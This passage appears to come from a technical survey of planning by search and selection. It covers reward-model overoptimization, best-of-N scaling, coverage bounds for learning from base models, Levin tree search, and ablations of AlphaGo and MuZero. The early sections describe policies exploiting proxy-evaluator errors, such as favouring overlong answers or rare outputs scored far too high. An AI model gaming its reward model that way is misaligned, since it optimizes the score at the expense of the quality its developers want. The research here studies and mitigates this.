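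Much later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they defined true quality using a "gold" reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that scores answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model scored higher. They then used the proxies to choose among answers from a GPT-3 language model and checked the chosen answers with the gold model.

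As N grew, the gold score of the winners first rose and then fell. The curve that fitted best was

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), with *d* = √KL,

where *R* is the gain in gold score and α and β depend on the proxy. They chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, so the larger experiment was a real prediction. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If a proxy's curve peaked at N = 100, for instance, the formula would put the return to zero at about five million candidates. At that point all the extra computation would have bought nothing over a single draw.

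Independent normal noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length, and strong selection will then favour answers that are far too long. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves fell more slowly.

The researchers also compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers overall but gained less from selection. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so in this experiment better proposals did not make the evaluator's errors any more harmful. Because the comparison covered only two sizes, it is weak evidence for a general rule.

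Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did for the same improvement. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the score, and a very small change in the right place can have a large effect. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise.

### Can a limit on divergence prevent this?

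Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, in the hope that the evaluator will stay reliable nearby. Kwa and colleagues show that whether this works depends on how heavy the tails of the evaluator's errors are. They write the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet no more true quality. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally produces an output whose score is far too high. A KL penalty doesn't rule out these policies, though training won't necessarily find one.

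They also consider a planner that accepts only candidates scoring above some threshold. When scoring errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted candidates back to that of an ordinary draw, since nearly all of them passed because their scores had huge errors. When the errors are independent and have light enough tails, average quality keeps rising with the threshold, provided that quality has no upper limit.

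The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed mostly light-tailed. One model's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a language model were approximately normally distributed, though its scores for random token strings were harder to classify. These results are somewhat reassuring about those two evaluators, but the favourable theorems also assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

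### When more candidates make the result worse

An evaluator can be accurate on average and still be unsafe to use with a large N. For example, an evaluator might correctly score 9,999 of every 10,000 candidates on a scale from 0 to 1, but give a score of 1 to the remaining candidate, which is worthless. Its root-mean-square error would be only 0.01. If no other candidate scores 1, the top-scoring candidate will be worthless about 0.1% of the time when N is 10 and 63% of the time when N is 10,000.

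In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-N can get worse in this way once N passes a threshold, even when the evaluator's average squared error over the proposals is small. They also observed this decline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N increased, the winners' scores from a learned reward model kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose and then fell. Their alternative algorithm uses a form of rejection sampling that stops pushing the score up beyond a chosen point. They prove that its performance does not deteriorate as N grows, and it didn't in their experiments. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also treats high scores pessimistically, and does so with a single existing reward model without retraining it.

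Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that, for any bounded measure of quality, the average true quality of the winner either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. This holds if quality itself changes direction at most once as the score rises, which covers the common case of an evaluator that is reliable except at the top of its range, but it does not hold in general. Suppose the lowest-scoring 90% of candidates have a quality of 0.5, the next 9% a quality of 1, the next 0.99% a quality of 0, and the top 0.01% a quality of 1. The winner's average quality is then 0.54 for a single draw, 0.73 for N = 10, 0.10 for N = 1,000 and almost 1 for N = 100,000, so it changes direction twice.

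A developer can look for the best N by comparing scores with true quality on a sample of candidates. Khalaf and colleagues tested a procedure for this with proxy evaluators trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When true quality peaked at some N, the procedure found that peak. They also tried softening the selection, so that the planner usually picks a high scorer but not always the highest. In an artificial test where the evaluator was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about N = 50. All of this requires some access to true quality, at least for calibration. If a planner is given a new objective through a learned evaluator, the developer would have to calibrate again, since the best N for the old evaluator may be too large for the new one.

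More training data for the evaluator also helps, but slowly. In a mathematical model by Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain grows as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the permitted divergence in nats. Increasing *K* much beyond log *M* brings no further gain and risks the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 8,192 candidates per prompt. As the training data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain that each proxy allowed closely followed √log *M*, which rises by about 40% over that 500-fold increase. With noisy labels and the smallest proxies, plain log *M* fitted slightly better, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

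Stepwise selection gives an imperfect evaluator more chances to make a mistake. If it keeps a good option 95% of the time at each step, it gets through ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares stepwise search with repeated sampling of complete solutions. Stepwise search did better with few samples, but its advantage disappeared as the number grew. In one comparison, repeated sampling overtook it at four samples and was about 20% ahead at 32. Stepwise search fell further behind on harder problems. One remedy is to let the planner undo earlier choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) analyses a method that occasionally erases generated text, and proves that this prevents the evaluator's errors from building up under a particular model of those errors.

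## How good must the proposals be before selection can work?

Finding the right plan in the ten-step example takes 33.2 bits. If the planner's learned proposals pick the right option half the time at each step, a whole plan is right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 draws on average. That makes the right plan 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, times as likely as under blind search, so learning supplies 23.2 of the bits and selection supplies the other 10.

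A single draw from the learned proposals produces the right plan 0.1% of the time. Selecting among 1,024 of these draws finds it about 63% of the time, while selecting among 1,024 blind draws finds it about once in ten million attempts. It would be misleading to attribute 70% of the success to the proposals, because it depends on combining them with selection.

How good the proposals must be depends heavily on the length of the plan. If a plan has *T* steps, each with one right option, and the planner draws *N* plans, it can expect one correct plan when the proposal distribution gives the right option probability *N*^(−1/*T*) at each step.

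| Steps in the plan | Accuracy needed per step, 1,000 draws | Accuracy needed per step, 1,000,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 98.6% |

For a thousand-step plan, drawing a thousand times as many proposals hardly lowers the standard they must meet. These figures assume that the planner scores only complete plans and that one wrong step ruins a plan, but many real tasks are less strict.

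### Splitting the bits

Let *S* be the set of plans that succeed, *u*(*S*) the probability that a blind draw lands in it, and *q*(*S*) the probability that a draw from the proposals does. Then

log 1/*u*(*S*) = log *q*(*S*)/*u*(*S*) + log 1/*q*(*S*).

The left side is the number of bits the task requires. The proposals supply log *q*(*S*)/*u*(*S*) of them, and selection supplies the remaining log 1/*q*(*S*). The equation is true of any planner because *q*(*S*) cancels, so it is an accounting identity rather than a finding about planning.

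Proposals can be worse than blind search. If they picked the right option only 5% of the time, selection would have to supply 43.2 bits, more than it would under blind search. Proposals that reduce the bits selection must supply by 23.2 for one goal may therefore increase them for another.

The split between proposals and selection also depends on which baseline planner counts as blind. If the baseline already has the rule that excludes five options at each step, it needs only 23.2 bits. The same learned proposals then contribute 13.2 of those bits. Selection still contributes the other 10, because a planner using those proposals needs 1,024 draws.

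The credit proposals get also depends on how we describe the actions. If we list a thousand muscle commands at each step instead of ten options, and one command is still right, the task requires 99.7 bits and the same proposals get credit for 89.7. Conversely, if a robot's list of actions includes "open the door" as a single item, much of the skill is built into the list. Anyone who claims that proposals supply 90% of a planner's competence therefore has to specify the baseline and the list of actions.

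### Imitating a better planner

Sometimes the aim is to reproduce a whole distribution of good plans, such as an expert's choices, using draws from a worse distribution. Importance sampling addresses a similar problem in statistics. It estimates averages under a target distribution using draws from a different one, weighting each draw by the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the proposals. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under a common condition, about exp(*D*) draws are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates, where *D* is the KL divergence of the target from the proposals in nats.

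A typical plan from the target is about exp(*D*) times rarer among the proposals than under the target. With far fewer than exp(*D*) draws, the sample will very probably contain only plans that the target hardly ever produces, and reweighting cannot fix that. In the ten-step example, the target always produces the right plan, so *D* is 10 bits, or 6.93 nats, and exp(6.93) ≈ 1,024.

The estimate requires the logarithm of the weight to vary little among plans drawn from the target. For example, suppose each proposal is a hundred tosses of a fair coin, and the target is a hundred tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The divergence is 36.8 nats, which gives about 10¹⁶ draws. Typical variation in the weights makes this uncertain by a factor of several hundred in either direction, but it is still more informative than the traditional calculation based on variance, which gives about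 3 × 10²¹.

The rule can fail badly when the weights vary a lot. Suppose the target chooses equally between two plans, but the proposals nearly always produce the first and produce the second only once in a million draws. Then exp(*D*) is 500, but 500 draws will almost certainly miss the second plan, which the target chooses half the time. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that the appropriate measure of divergence depends on what one wants to estimate. For rare events, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a simple necessary and sufficient condition, closing a gap in Chatterjee and Diaconis's approach.

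Selection can work even when the number of possible plans is huge. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider paths from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner that move only up or right. The target distribution is uniform over all such paths. Each proposal is generated by tossing a fair coin at every step until the path hits an edge, after which the remaining steps are forced. On a grid 100 squares wide there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ paths, yet exp(*D*) is only about 4, because the coin-toss distribution is already close to the target.

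Imitating an expert can also be harder than the planner's actual task. Suppose a thousand plans would succeed, all equally likely under the proposals, and the expert always uses the same one. A planner that must match the expert then needs, on average, a thousand times as many draws as one that can use any successful plan.

### Searching in order of probability

A planner that knows the probabilities of its proposals doesn't have to sample them at random. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) analyses Levin tree search, which builds a tree of partial plans. To expand a partial plan, the search predicts where it leads, checks whether it has reached the goal and, if not, adds every possible next action. It always expands the partial plan *n* with the lowest *d*(*n*)/π(*n*), where π(*n*) is the probability the policy gives to its sequence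 of actions and *d*(*n*) is its depth, counting the empty plan as depth 1.

"Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees" proves that Levin tree search reaches a solution after at most *d*(*n*)/π(*n*) expansions, where *d*(*n*) is the depth of solution *n*, π(*n*) is the probability the policy assigns to the path leading to it, and *n* is the solution with the smallest ratio. The guarantee requires actions with predictable results, a single agent, and a policy supplied in advance. The planner must recognise the goal when it reaches it, but does not have to judge how close it is beforehand.

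To prove the bound, let *c* be the value of *d*/π at the solution. When the search reaches the solution, every partial plan it has expanded has a value of at most *c*. Each partial plan at a tip of the expanded tree therefore has depth at most *c* × π, so it and its earlier stages account for at most that many expansions. Each partial plan divides its probability among its continuations, so the probabilities of the tips add up to at most 1, and the total number of expansions is at most *c*. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) compares the probability to a litre of water that starts at the root and divides at every branch.

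With the half-right proposals, the ten-step solution has depth 11 and probability 1/1,024, so the limit is 11 × 1,024 = 11,264 expansions. The search has to rank plans by depth as well as probability. If it always expanded the most probable plan, and an endless chain of forced moves kept a probability of 1/2, it would follow that chain and never reach a solution with a probability of 1/4.

Random sampling does better when there are many solutions, each of them unlikely. If a thousand solutions each have a probability of one in a million, a random draw succeeds about once in a thousand tries. But the Levin bound uses only the best single solution, so its upper limit on expansions is a million times the depth.

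*Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021) proves that no search algorithm can do much better than the Levin bound on every problem. The proof uses a tree of separate branches and places the solution only after the algorithm has explored for a while. This is a worst case, and a planner with other information may do far better on a particular problem. Orseau and colleagues tested their methods on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, using a policy from a trained neural network. The methods were competitive with a leading general planner that used heuristic estimates of distance instead of a policy.

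### Learning from a weak base model

A planner with poor proposals might try to learn better ones. A base language model, which has learned to imitate text, does this when developers train it further with rewards. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) ask how much a well-designed learning algorithm can compensate for a poor base model.

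They judge the base model by its coverage of good responses. Let π\* be the policy that maximizes reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. The coverage coefficient *C* is the largest value of π\*(*y* | *x*)/π_base(*y* | *x*) over all prompts *x* and responses *y*. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one, so a high coefficient means poor coverage. In the ten-step example, *C* is about 1,024 when β is small.

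*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) averages, over prompts, one divided by the base model's probability of a correct response. This average can hide large differences between prompts. If the probability is one half on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, the average is about 10,000, even though a typical prompt needs only about two draws.

Foster and colleagues count the responses a learner samples separately from the responses whose reward it checks. Their lower bound on sampling concerns a simple family of policies in which *d* adjustable parameters θ tilt the base model:

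π_θ(*y*) ∝ π_base(*y*) exp(⟨θ, φ(*y*)⟩/β).

Here φ(*y*) is a list of *d* features of the response, and ⟨θ, φ(*y*)⟩ measures how closely θ lines up with them. The learner can choose any θ and sample from the tilted model, but it sees the features of a response only after sampling it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If there are *Y* possible responses, any learner that works on all such problems with coverage coefficient up to *C* must either check the rewards of at least *Y*/8 responses or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

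min{e^(β²*d*/2), e^(1/(2β)), *C*}.

With β = 0.02 and *d* = 125,000, the two exponential terms are both about 72 billion. If *C* is a million, the learner therefore needs on the order of a million samples.

The proof constructs a problem with one hidden response that earns a reward. The base model produces it with a tiny probability and otherwise produces a useless response. The hidden response's features point in a secret direction θ\*, and all other responses have features of zero. A learner that knew θ\* could set θ = θ\* and multiply the odds of the hidden response by e^(1/β). But until the learner draws the hidden response, its observations contain no information about θ\*.

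Finding a useful direction by brute force takes a number of guesses exponential in *d*, because nearly every direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to θ\*. A guess lines up with θ\* by more than β with probability at most e^(−β²*d*/2), and a guess that lines up less than this multiplies the odds by at most e, or about 2.7. The learner can instead keep drawing until the hidden response appears, which takes about *C* draws. It could also ignore the model and check the rewards of arbitrary responses, but each check finds the hidden one with probability 1/(*Y* − 1), which is why learners that check a large share of all responses are an exception.

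Foster and colleagues complete the proof by imagining a copy of the learner that receives only uninformative answers. These answers don't indicate which response is hidden, so the copy fails at least half the time. The real learner does better only if one of its queries reveals the hidden response, and the total probability of this grows too slowly as it makes more queries.

The theorem shows only that some tasks are hard in this way. Its construction uses a single prompt, so the learner has no easier prompts to practice on. The learner also has no access to the probabilities the model assigns to its responses, and the researchers note that access to them could make a similar bound harder to prove.

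They also give an algorithm that comes close to the limit for this family of policies. It draws many responses from the base model but checks a response's reward only when its features differ enough from those already covered. As *C* grows, the algorithm needs more samples but not more reward checks. A base model that almost never produces a good response therefore hinders learning here, even though having only rare access to a good evaluator does not.

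Later work reduces the extra computation that poor coverage requires. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) studies a learner that uses a checker to choose which prompts to practise on. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the computation it needs falls from *dC*/ε to *dC* + *d*/ε, where ε is the permitted error rate and *d* now measures the complexity of the class of models. With *d* = 10, *C* = 1,000 and ε = 1%, it falls from a million to 11,000. Poor coverage still adds computation at the start, but that amount no longer grows as the permitted error rate shrinks.

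### Replacing coverage with a better evaluator

Learned proposals have a much smaller advantage over blind ones if the planner can judge unfinished plans. Suppose that in the ten-step example an evaluator could tell exactly whether the beginning of a plan is right. Learned proposals would need two draws per step on average, or 20 in total, and blind proposals would need ten per step, or 100 in total. Learned proposals would then reduce the number of draws by a factor of five, compared with about ten million when the evaluator recognises only complete successes.

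*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives the general version for language models. If *V* is an exact value function, in the sense of the expected final score when the base model completes a partial response, the planner can choose each next piece of text *a* according to

π\*(*a*) ∝ π_base(*a*) × *V*(the response so far, followed by *a*).

The computation required then grows with the length of the response times the coverage coefficient for a single step, rather than with the coefficient for the whole response. A coefficient of 2 at each of *H* steps can mean a coefficient of 2^*H* for the whole response. Foster and colleagues obtain a similar reduction for a learner that can return to partial responses and try different continuations, provided that a simple policy of the same stepwise form can represent the best one. They describe this result as a proof of concept.

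An outcome predictor makes such returns possible for other kinds of planning. A cook can't undo burning the rice, but with a good predictor can imagine the moment before it burned as often as necessary. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) applies a related idea to Levin tree search by starting new searches from intermediate states. If our planner recognised the right halfway point, it could find each half of the plan in about 32 draws, so the whole plan would take about 64 draws instead of 1,024.

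An exact value function usually takes too much computation, so developers often train an approximate one on completions sampled from the base model. Blind completions of the ten-step plan almost never succeed, even after a correct first step, while completions drawn from the learned proposals succeed once in 512 tries. Good proposals therefore give the evaluator much more useful training data.

An evaluator whose estimates lag by even one step can be useless to a planner that cannot backtrack. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes such an evaluator, which gives all the options at the current step the same score. Choosing step by step with this evaluator is no better than following the base model. But its estimates do show whether the previous step was good, so a planner that can backtrack may still be able to use them.

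The formula for π\* also shows that the division between proposals and evaluator is partly arbitrary. Multiplying the proposals by the value function gives new proposals that need no further selection, and dividing these by the old proposals recovers the relative values of the options. The theorems about coverage show that if an evaluator recognises only finished successes, the planner must get its guidance from somewhere else. They do not show that competence has to lie in the proposals, because the same knowledge can be in either part.

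In the ten-step example, a perfect predictor and the objective together determine which plan is right, so in principle no information is missing. The difficulty is finding that plan. The product of two large primes likewise determines both primes, but may be of no practical help in finding them. When learned proposals supply 23.2 bits to a planner with a perfect predictor, they save it the computation of working out what the predictor and objective already imply. For a planner that has solved related tasks, *Verification with Transfer* (2026) distinguishes the information those tasks provide from the information the planner can use, and measures the gap in calls to a checker.

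## In game-playing programs, does the skill lie in the network or in the search?

Board games make it easier to test a planner's components separately. The rules of Go perfectly predict the outcome of a move, apart from the opponent's choice of reply, and a program can easily check who has won. But blind search is hopeless because a player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games.

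In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. Its successors include AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, and MuZero, which had to learn its own outcome predictor. All of them combine a policy network with Monte Carlo tree search, so researchers can remove either one and measure how much worse the program plays.

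### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The search builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move. For every move *a* from a position *s*, it stores three numbers. *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average evaluation of the positions it has led to.

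Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one path down the tree, choosing moves for both players. At every position it takes the move with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* × *P*(*s*, *a*) × √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)),

where *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has tried any move from *s*, and *c* sets how much it explores. The path ends at a position that is new to the tree. There the network gives a probability to each legal move and estimates who will win. The search then goes back along the path, adds one to the count of each move on it, and averages the new estimate into each *Q*. When time runs out, the program plays the move that it has tried most often.

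The policy's probabilities affect the search only through the second term, an exploration bonus that *Minibal* (2026) calls PUCT. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) gives MuZero's *c* as 1.25 + ln((*N*(*s*) + 19,653)/19,652), which stays close to 1.25 in searches of up to about a thousand simulations.

Suppose *c* is 1.25, evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and untried moves start at 0. The search has found a move worth 0.2. If the policy gives another move a probability of 40%, the search will try it almost at once. If the policy gives it 0.4%, the bonus does not reach 0.2 until the search has run about 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used for each move in training.

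A uniform policy would give each of 250 legal moves exactly 0.4%. The search would then tend to stay with the first move that looked good. Raising *c* a hundredfold would fix this, but every move would get the larger bonus, so 1,600 simulations would be divided among all 250 moves. Each would get about six, enough to look at the resulting position and five of the opponent's replies. If a policy instead narrowed every position to three plausible moves, the same number of simulations could cover every line of play six moves deep, since 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092.

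The bonus for a move shrinks as the search tries it more often, so with enough simulations the evaluations determine the choice. Monte Carlo tree search eventually converges to optimal play, and a good policy makes it useful much sooner. In a short search, the policy also strongly influences the final choice. If all moves have the same evaluation, the search tries each one roughly in proportion to its probability and so repeats the policy's preferences. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that such short searches can produce many training positions but little new information about which moves are good.

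### Taking AlphaGo apart

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained AlphaGo's policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It learned to predict the human move 57% of the time. To evaluate a position, the full program averaged two estimates of the winner, one made directly by a value network and one from *rollouts*, which played the game to the end with a fast, crude policy.

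AlphaGo's developers held a tournament between versions of the program with different parts missing, giving each version five seconds per move. On the Elo scale they used, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games.

| Source of proposals | Evaluators used in the search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2,890 |
| Policy network | Rollouts | 2,416 |
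| Policy network | Value network | 2,177 |
| Policy network | No search | 1,517 |
| Simple pattern-based policy | Value network and rollouts | 2,077 |
| Simple pattern-based policy | Value network | 1,655 |
| Simple pattern-based policy | Rollouts | 1,457 |

Removing search from the full program lowered its rating by 1,373 points, and replacing the policy network lowered it by 813. The larger drop does not show that search matters more than proposals. The versions without the policy network still had proposals from a simpler policy based on local patterns of stones, so the 813 points measure the advantage of good proposals over crude ones. A uniform policy would probably have done worse than the simpler policy. Removing search also removed both evaluators and any use of the rules to look ahead.

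The policy network alone was rated 1,517, about as strong as a rollout search with the crude proposals, which was rated 1,457. Together they reached 2,416, so adding search to the policy gained 899 points, and adding the policy to the search gained 959. Each is worth far more in combination than its own rating suggests, and we can't use these figures to work out how many of the points belong to either one.

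Ratings also don't show how results vary by opponent. The version with both evaluators but no policy network was rated 560 points above the policy network without search, which implies that the policy network should win about 4% of the games between them. The policy network won 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 33% to 65%. Against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs at the time, the searching version won 80% of its games and the policy network only 8%.

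AlphaGo played better when its search used proposals from the weaker of two policy networks. Silver and colleagues had improved a copy of the original network through reinforcement learning, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, the copy also won 85% of games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues suggest that the original gave better proposals because humans consider a diverse set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still calls the result surprising and says the reasons need more study.

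A policy that picks the best move 70% of the time plays well, but if it gives the best move almost no probability in the other cases, search has little chance to correct its mistakes. To guard against this during training, AlphaGo Zero's designers mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the move probabilities at the start of each search so that the search could try any legal move.

Proposals also take time to compute. One of the larger policy networks, which averaged its predictions over eight rotations and reflections of the board, won 69% of games against AlphaGo's usual policy network when both played without search. When AlphaGo used this larger network to guide its search, AlphaGo won only 5% of games. Each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of about 5, so the program could examine far fewer positions in the time allowed.

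### A stronger network gained more from search

AlphaGo Zero uses one network for both move probabilities and evaluations, without rollouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* gives the full program a rating of 5,185. When the network played its most probable move without search, its rating was 3,055. This was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion using search on 176 graphics processors.

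"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" fixed the ratings of older programs at their earlier values, so we can roughly compare the two generations. Without search, the network's rating rose by about 1,500 points, from 1,517 for AlphaGo to 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero. Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero, compared with 1,373 to AlphaGo, though AlphaGo Zero also had more specialised hardware. If a good network made search unnecessary, search should have added less to AlphaGo Zero. Elo has no natural zero, so only differences between ratings are meaningful, and the network's 3,055 points out of 5,185 don't show that it had 59% of the skill.

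Changing the network could also greatly affect playing strength, even with the same search. The AlphaGo Zero researchers trained four networks on identical data and connected each to the program's search. A more modern network design raised the rating by over 600 points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. They attribute part of the second gain to faster computation.

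The network's 3,055 points also depend on search. AlphaGo Zero started from completely random play and learned from games against itself (DeepMind, 2017). Search chose the moves in those games, and the network learned to imitate them. When the network plays a match without search, it still uses what it learned from search in training.

### Trading training for search

If training can store the results of search, a developer can put computing power into either training or search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off with AlphaZero-style players of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. With ten times as much computation in training, a player could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the computation in search. If this ratio held over a larger range, a player with a hundred times the training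 would need only about 1/225 of the search.

Training is done once, but search is repeated on every move, so more training is especially attractive for a program that will play many games. Extra search also brings diminishing returns. With two seconds per move on a single machine, AlphaGo's rating rose from 2,203 with one search thread to 2,890 with 40. Spreading the search over many machines, with 176 graphics processors instead of 8, raised the rating to 3,140. Using 280 graphics processors added only 28 points.

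### Search in training and search at test time

Hamrick and colleagues separated the roles of search more carefully, using MuZero on eight tasks. Five were games, namely the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, a simplified maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, and Go on a small 9 × 9 board. The other three were simulated control problems: swinging up and balancing a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), making an animal figure run (Cheetah), and making a human figure stand up (Humanoid).

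MuZero normally uses search in three ways. During training, it uses search to choose actions, which determines what experience it collects, and to produce improved choices for the policy to imitate. At test time, it uses search to choose actions again. Hamrick and colleagues trained versions that used search for only some of these purposes. They scaled the scores so that a randomly initialised policy got 0% and full MuZero got 100%.

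A version that looked only one step ahead to improve its policy, and otherwise acted without search, had a median score of 46.7% across tasks. Using deeper search only to compute the policy's learning targets raised the median to 68.5%, and using it only to collect experience raised it to 66.7%. Using it for both, still with no search at test time, raised the median to 90.3%.

The medians hide large differences between tasks. None of the versions in this table used search at test time.

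| Task | Search for learning targets only | Search for collecting experience only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| 9 × 9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |

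On six of the eight tasks, a policy trained with search kept at least 87% of the full score without searching at test time. It lost about two thirds of the score in Acrobot and nearly half in Go, where its win rate against Pachi fell from 72% to 40%. Sokoban was among the six, but removing search there still cut the share of puzzles solved from 97% to 85%, leaving five times as many unsolved.

On many tasks, most of the skill at test time is in the policy, but much of that skill came from search during training. Examining only the finished program could therefore understate how much search contributes. The policies that scored 90.3% and 46.7% both acted without search, and they differed in how much search the program had used in training. Going by the medians, about four fifths of the improvement over one-step planning came through training and only one fifth from search at test time.

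When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search used in training to two steps, the resulting policies still performed reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search improved performance on those two tasks and on Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but worsened it on Minipacman. More simulations in training generally helped, though too many hurt performance on several tasks.

### Search that ignores the policy

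Hamrick and colleagues also replaced Monte Carlo tree search in trained programs with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. This search ignored the policy's probabilities and chose the action with the highest value. They did not run this test on Go. On the other tasks, performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned predictor. Sokoban has only five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one, but trying each once and choosing the one with the highest value was much worse than following the policy without search.

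The predictor was perfect in this test, so the mistakes came from the value function. It had learned mainly from situations that the policy led to, and Hamrick and colleagues think it made large errors about the results of actions the policy would rarely take. Breadth-first search examines all of those actions and can easily choose one that the value function overrates. Good proposals therefore save time and also reduce the risk of choosing an action because it was overrated, since they keep the search among situations that the value function can score reliably.

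However, the comparison changed both the proposals and how the search combined values. The breadth-first version used the highest value found below each action, while MuZero's usual search averages the values. Taking the highest of several noisy values favours overestimates, so this change may explain some of the collapse. A search that ignored the policy but averaged its evaluations would be a cleaner test.

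A perfect predictor helped surprisingly little, even with the usual search. Replacing MuZero's learned predictor with the simulator gave a median gain of about two percentage points over the original program, with up to 625 simulations per action. Scores in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. With the learned predictor, 625 simulations gave slightly worse results than the program's normal search.

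In another test, programs trained on only 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes played in new ones. Search with the perfect simulator improved their scores somewhat, but the scores levelled off well below those of a program trained on that kind of maze. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that in difficult environments, search needs a good policy or value function to guide it, even when the predictor is accurate. This is a problem for the oracle construction, which is based on the assumption that accurate prediction is the hard part.

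Hamrick and colleagues raise the possibility that most of their tasks were too easy to show what search can do, since only Acrobot and Go benefited strongly from search at test time. They also trained each program for a single task, so the results don't show how well search could adapt an old policy to a new objective.

### Newer comparisons

AlphaGo's ratings and MuZero's 2020 results on these tasks are old, and newer networks can do much more without search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes chess networks that play at up to human master strength with almost no search during the game, although the strongest of them learned from games played with search. The claim of master strength is also uncertain, because ratings depend on the pool of players and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

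Many papers still report only the strength of the complete program. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025) points out that you can't tell from this figure whether a change taught the network something or only helped the search correct the network's mistakes during play. Its experiment adds a module that guides the search towards certain tactical responses in training, but never gives the module's output to the network. If the network still responds this way after the researchers remove the module, it must have learned to do so from the search's choices and the resulting games. The researchers can also switch the module on for a network trained without it, to measure how much the module contributes during play alone.

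## How do planners for robots choose which actions to consider?

A robot can't list all its possible actions the way a Go program can list its legal moves, because each joint accepts a continuous range of commands. It may also need new commands several times a second. Many robots therefore use model predictive control (MPC). The robot searches for a good sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first action or two, observes the result and searches again.

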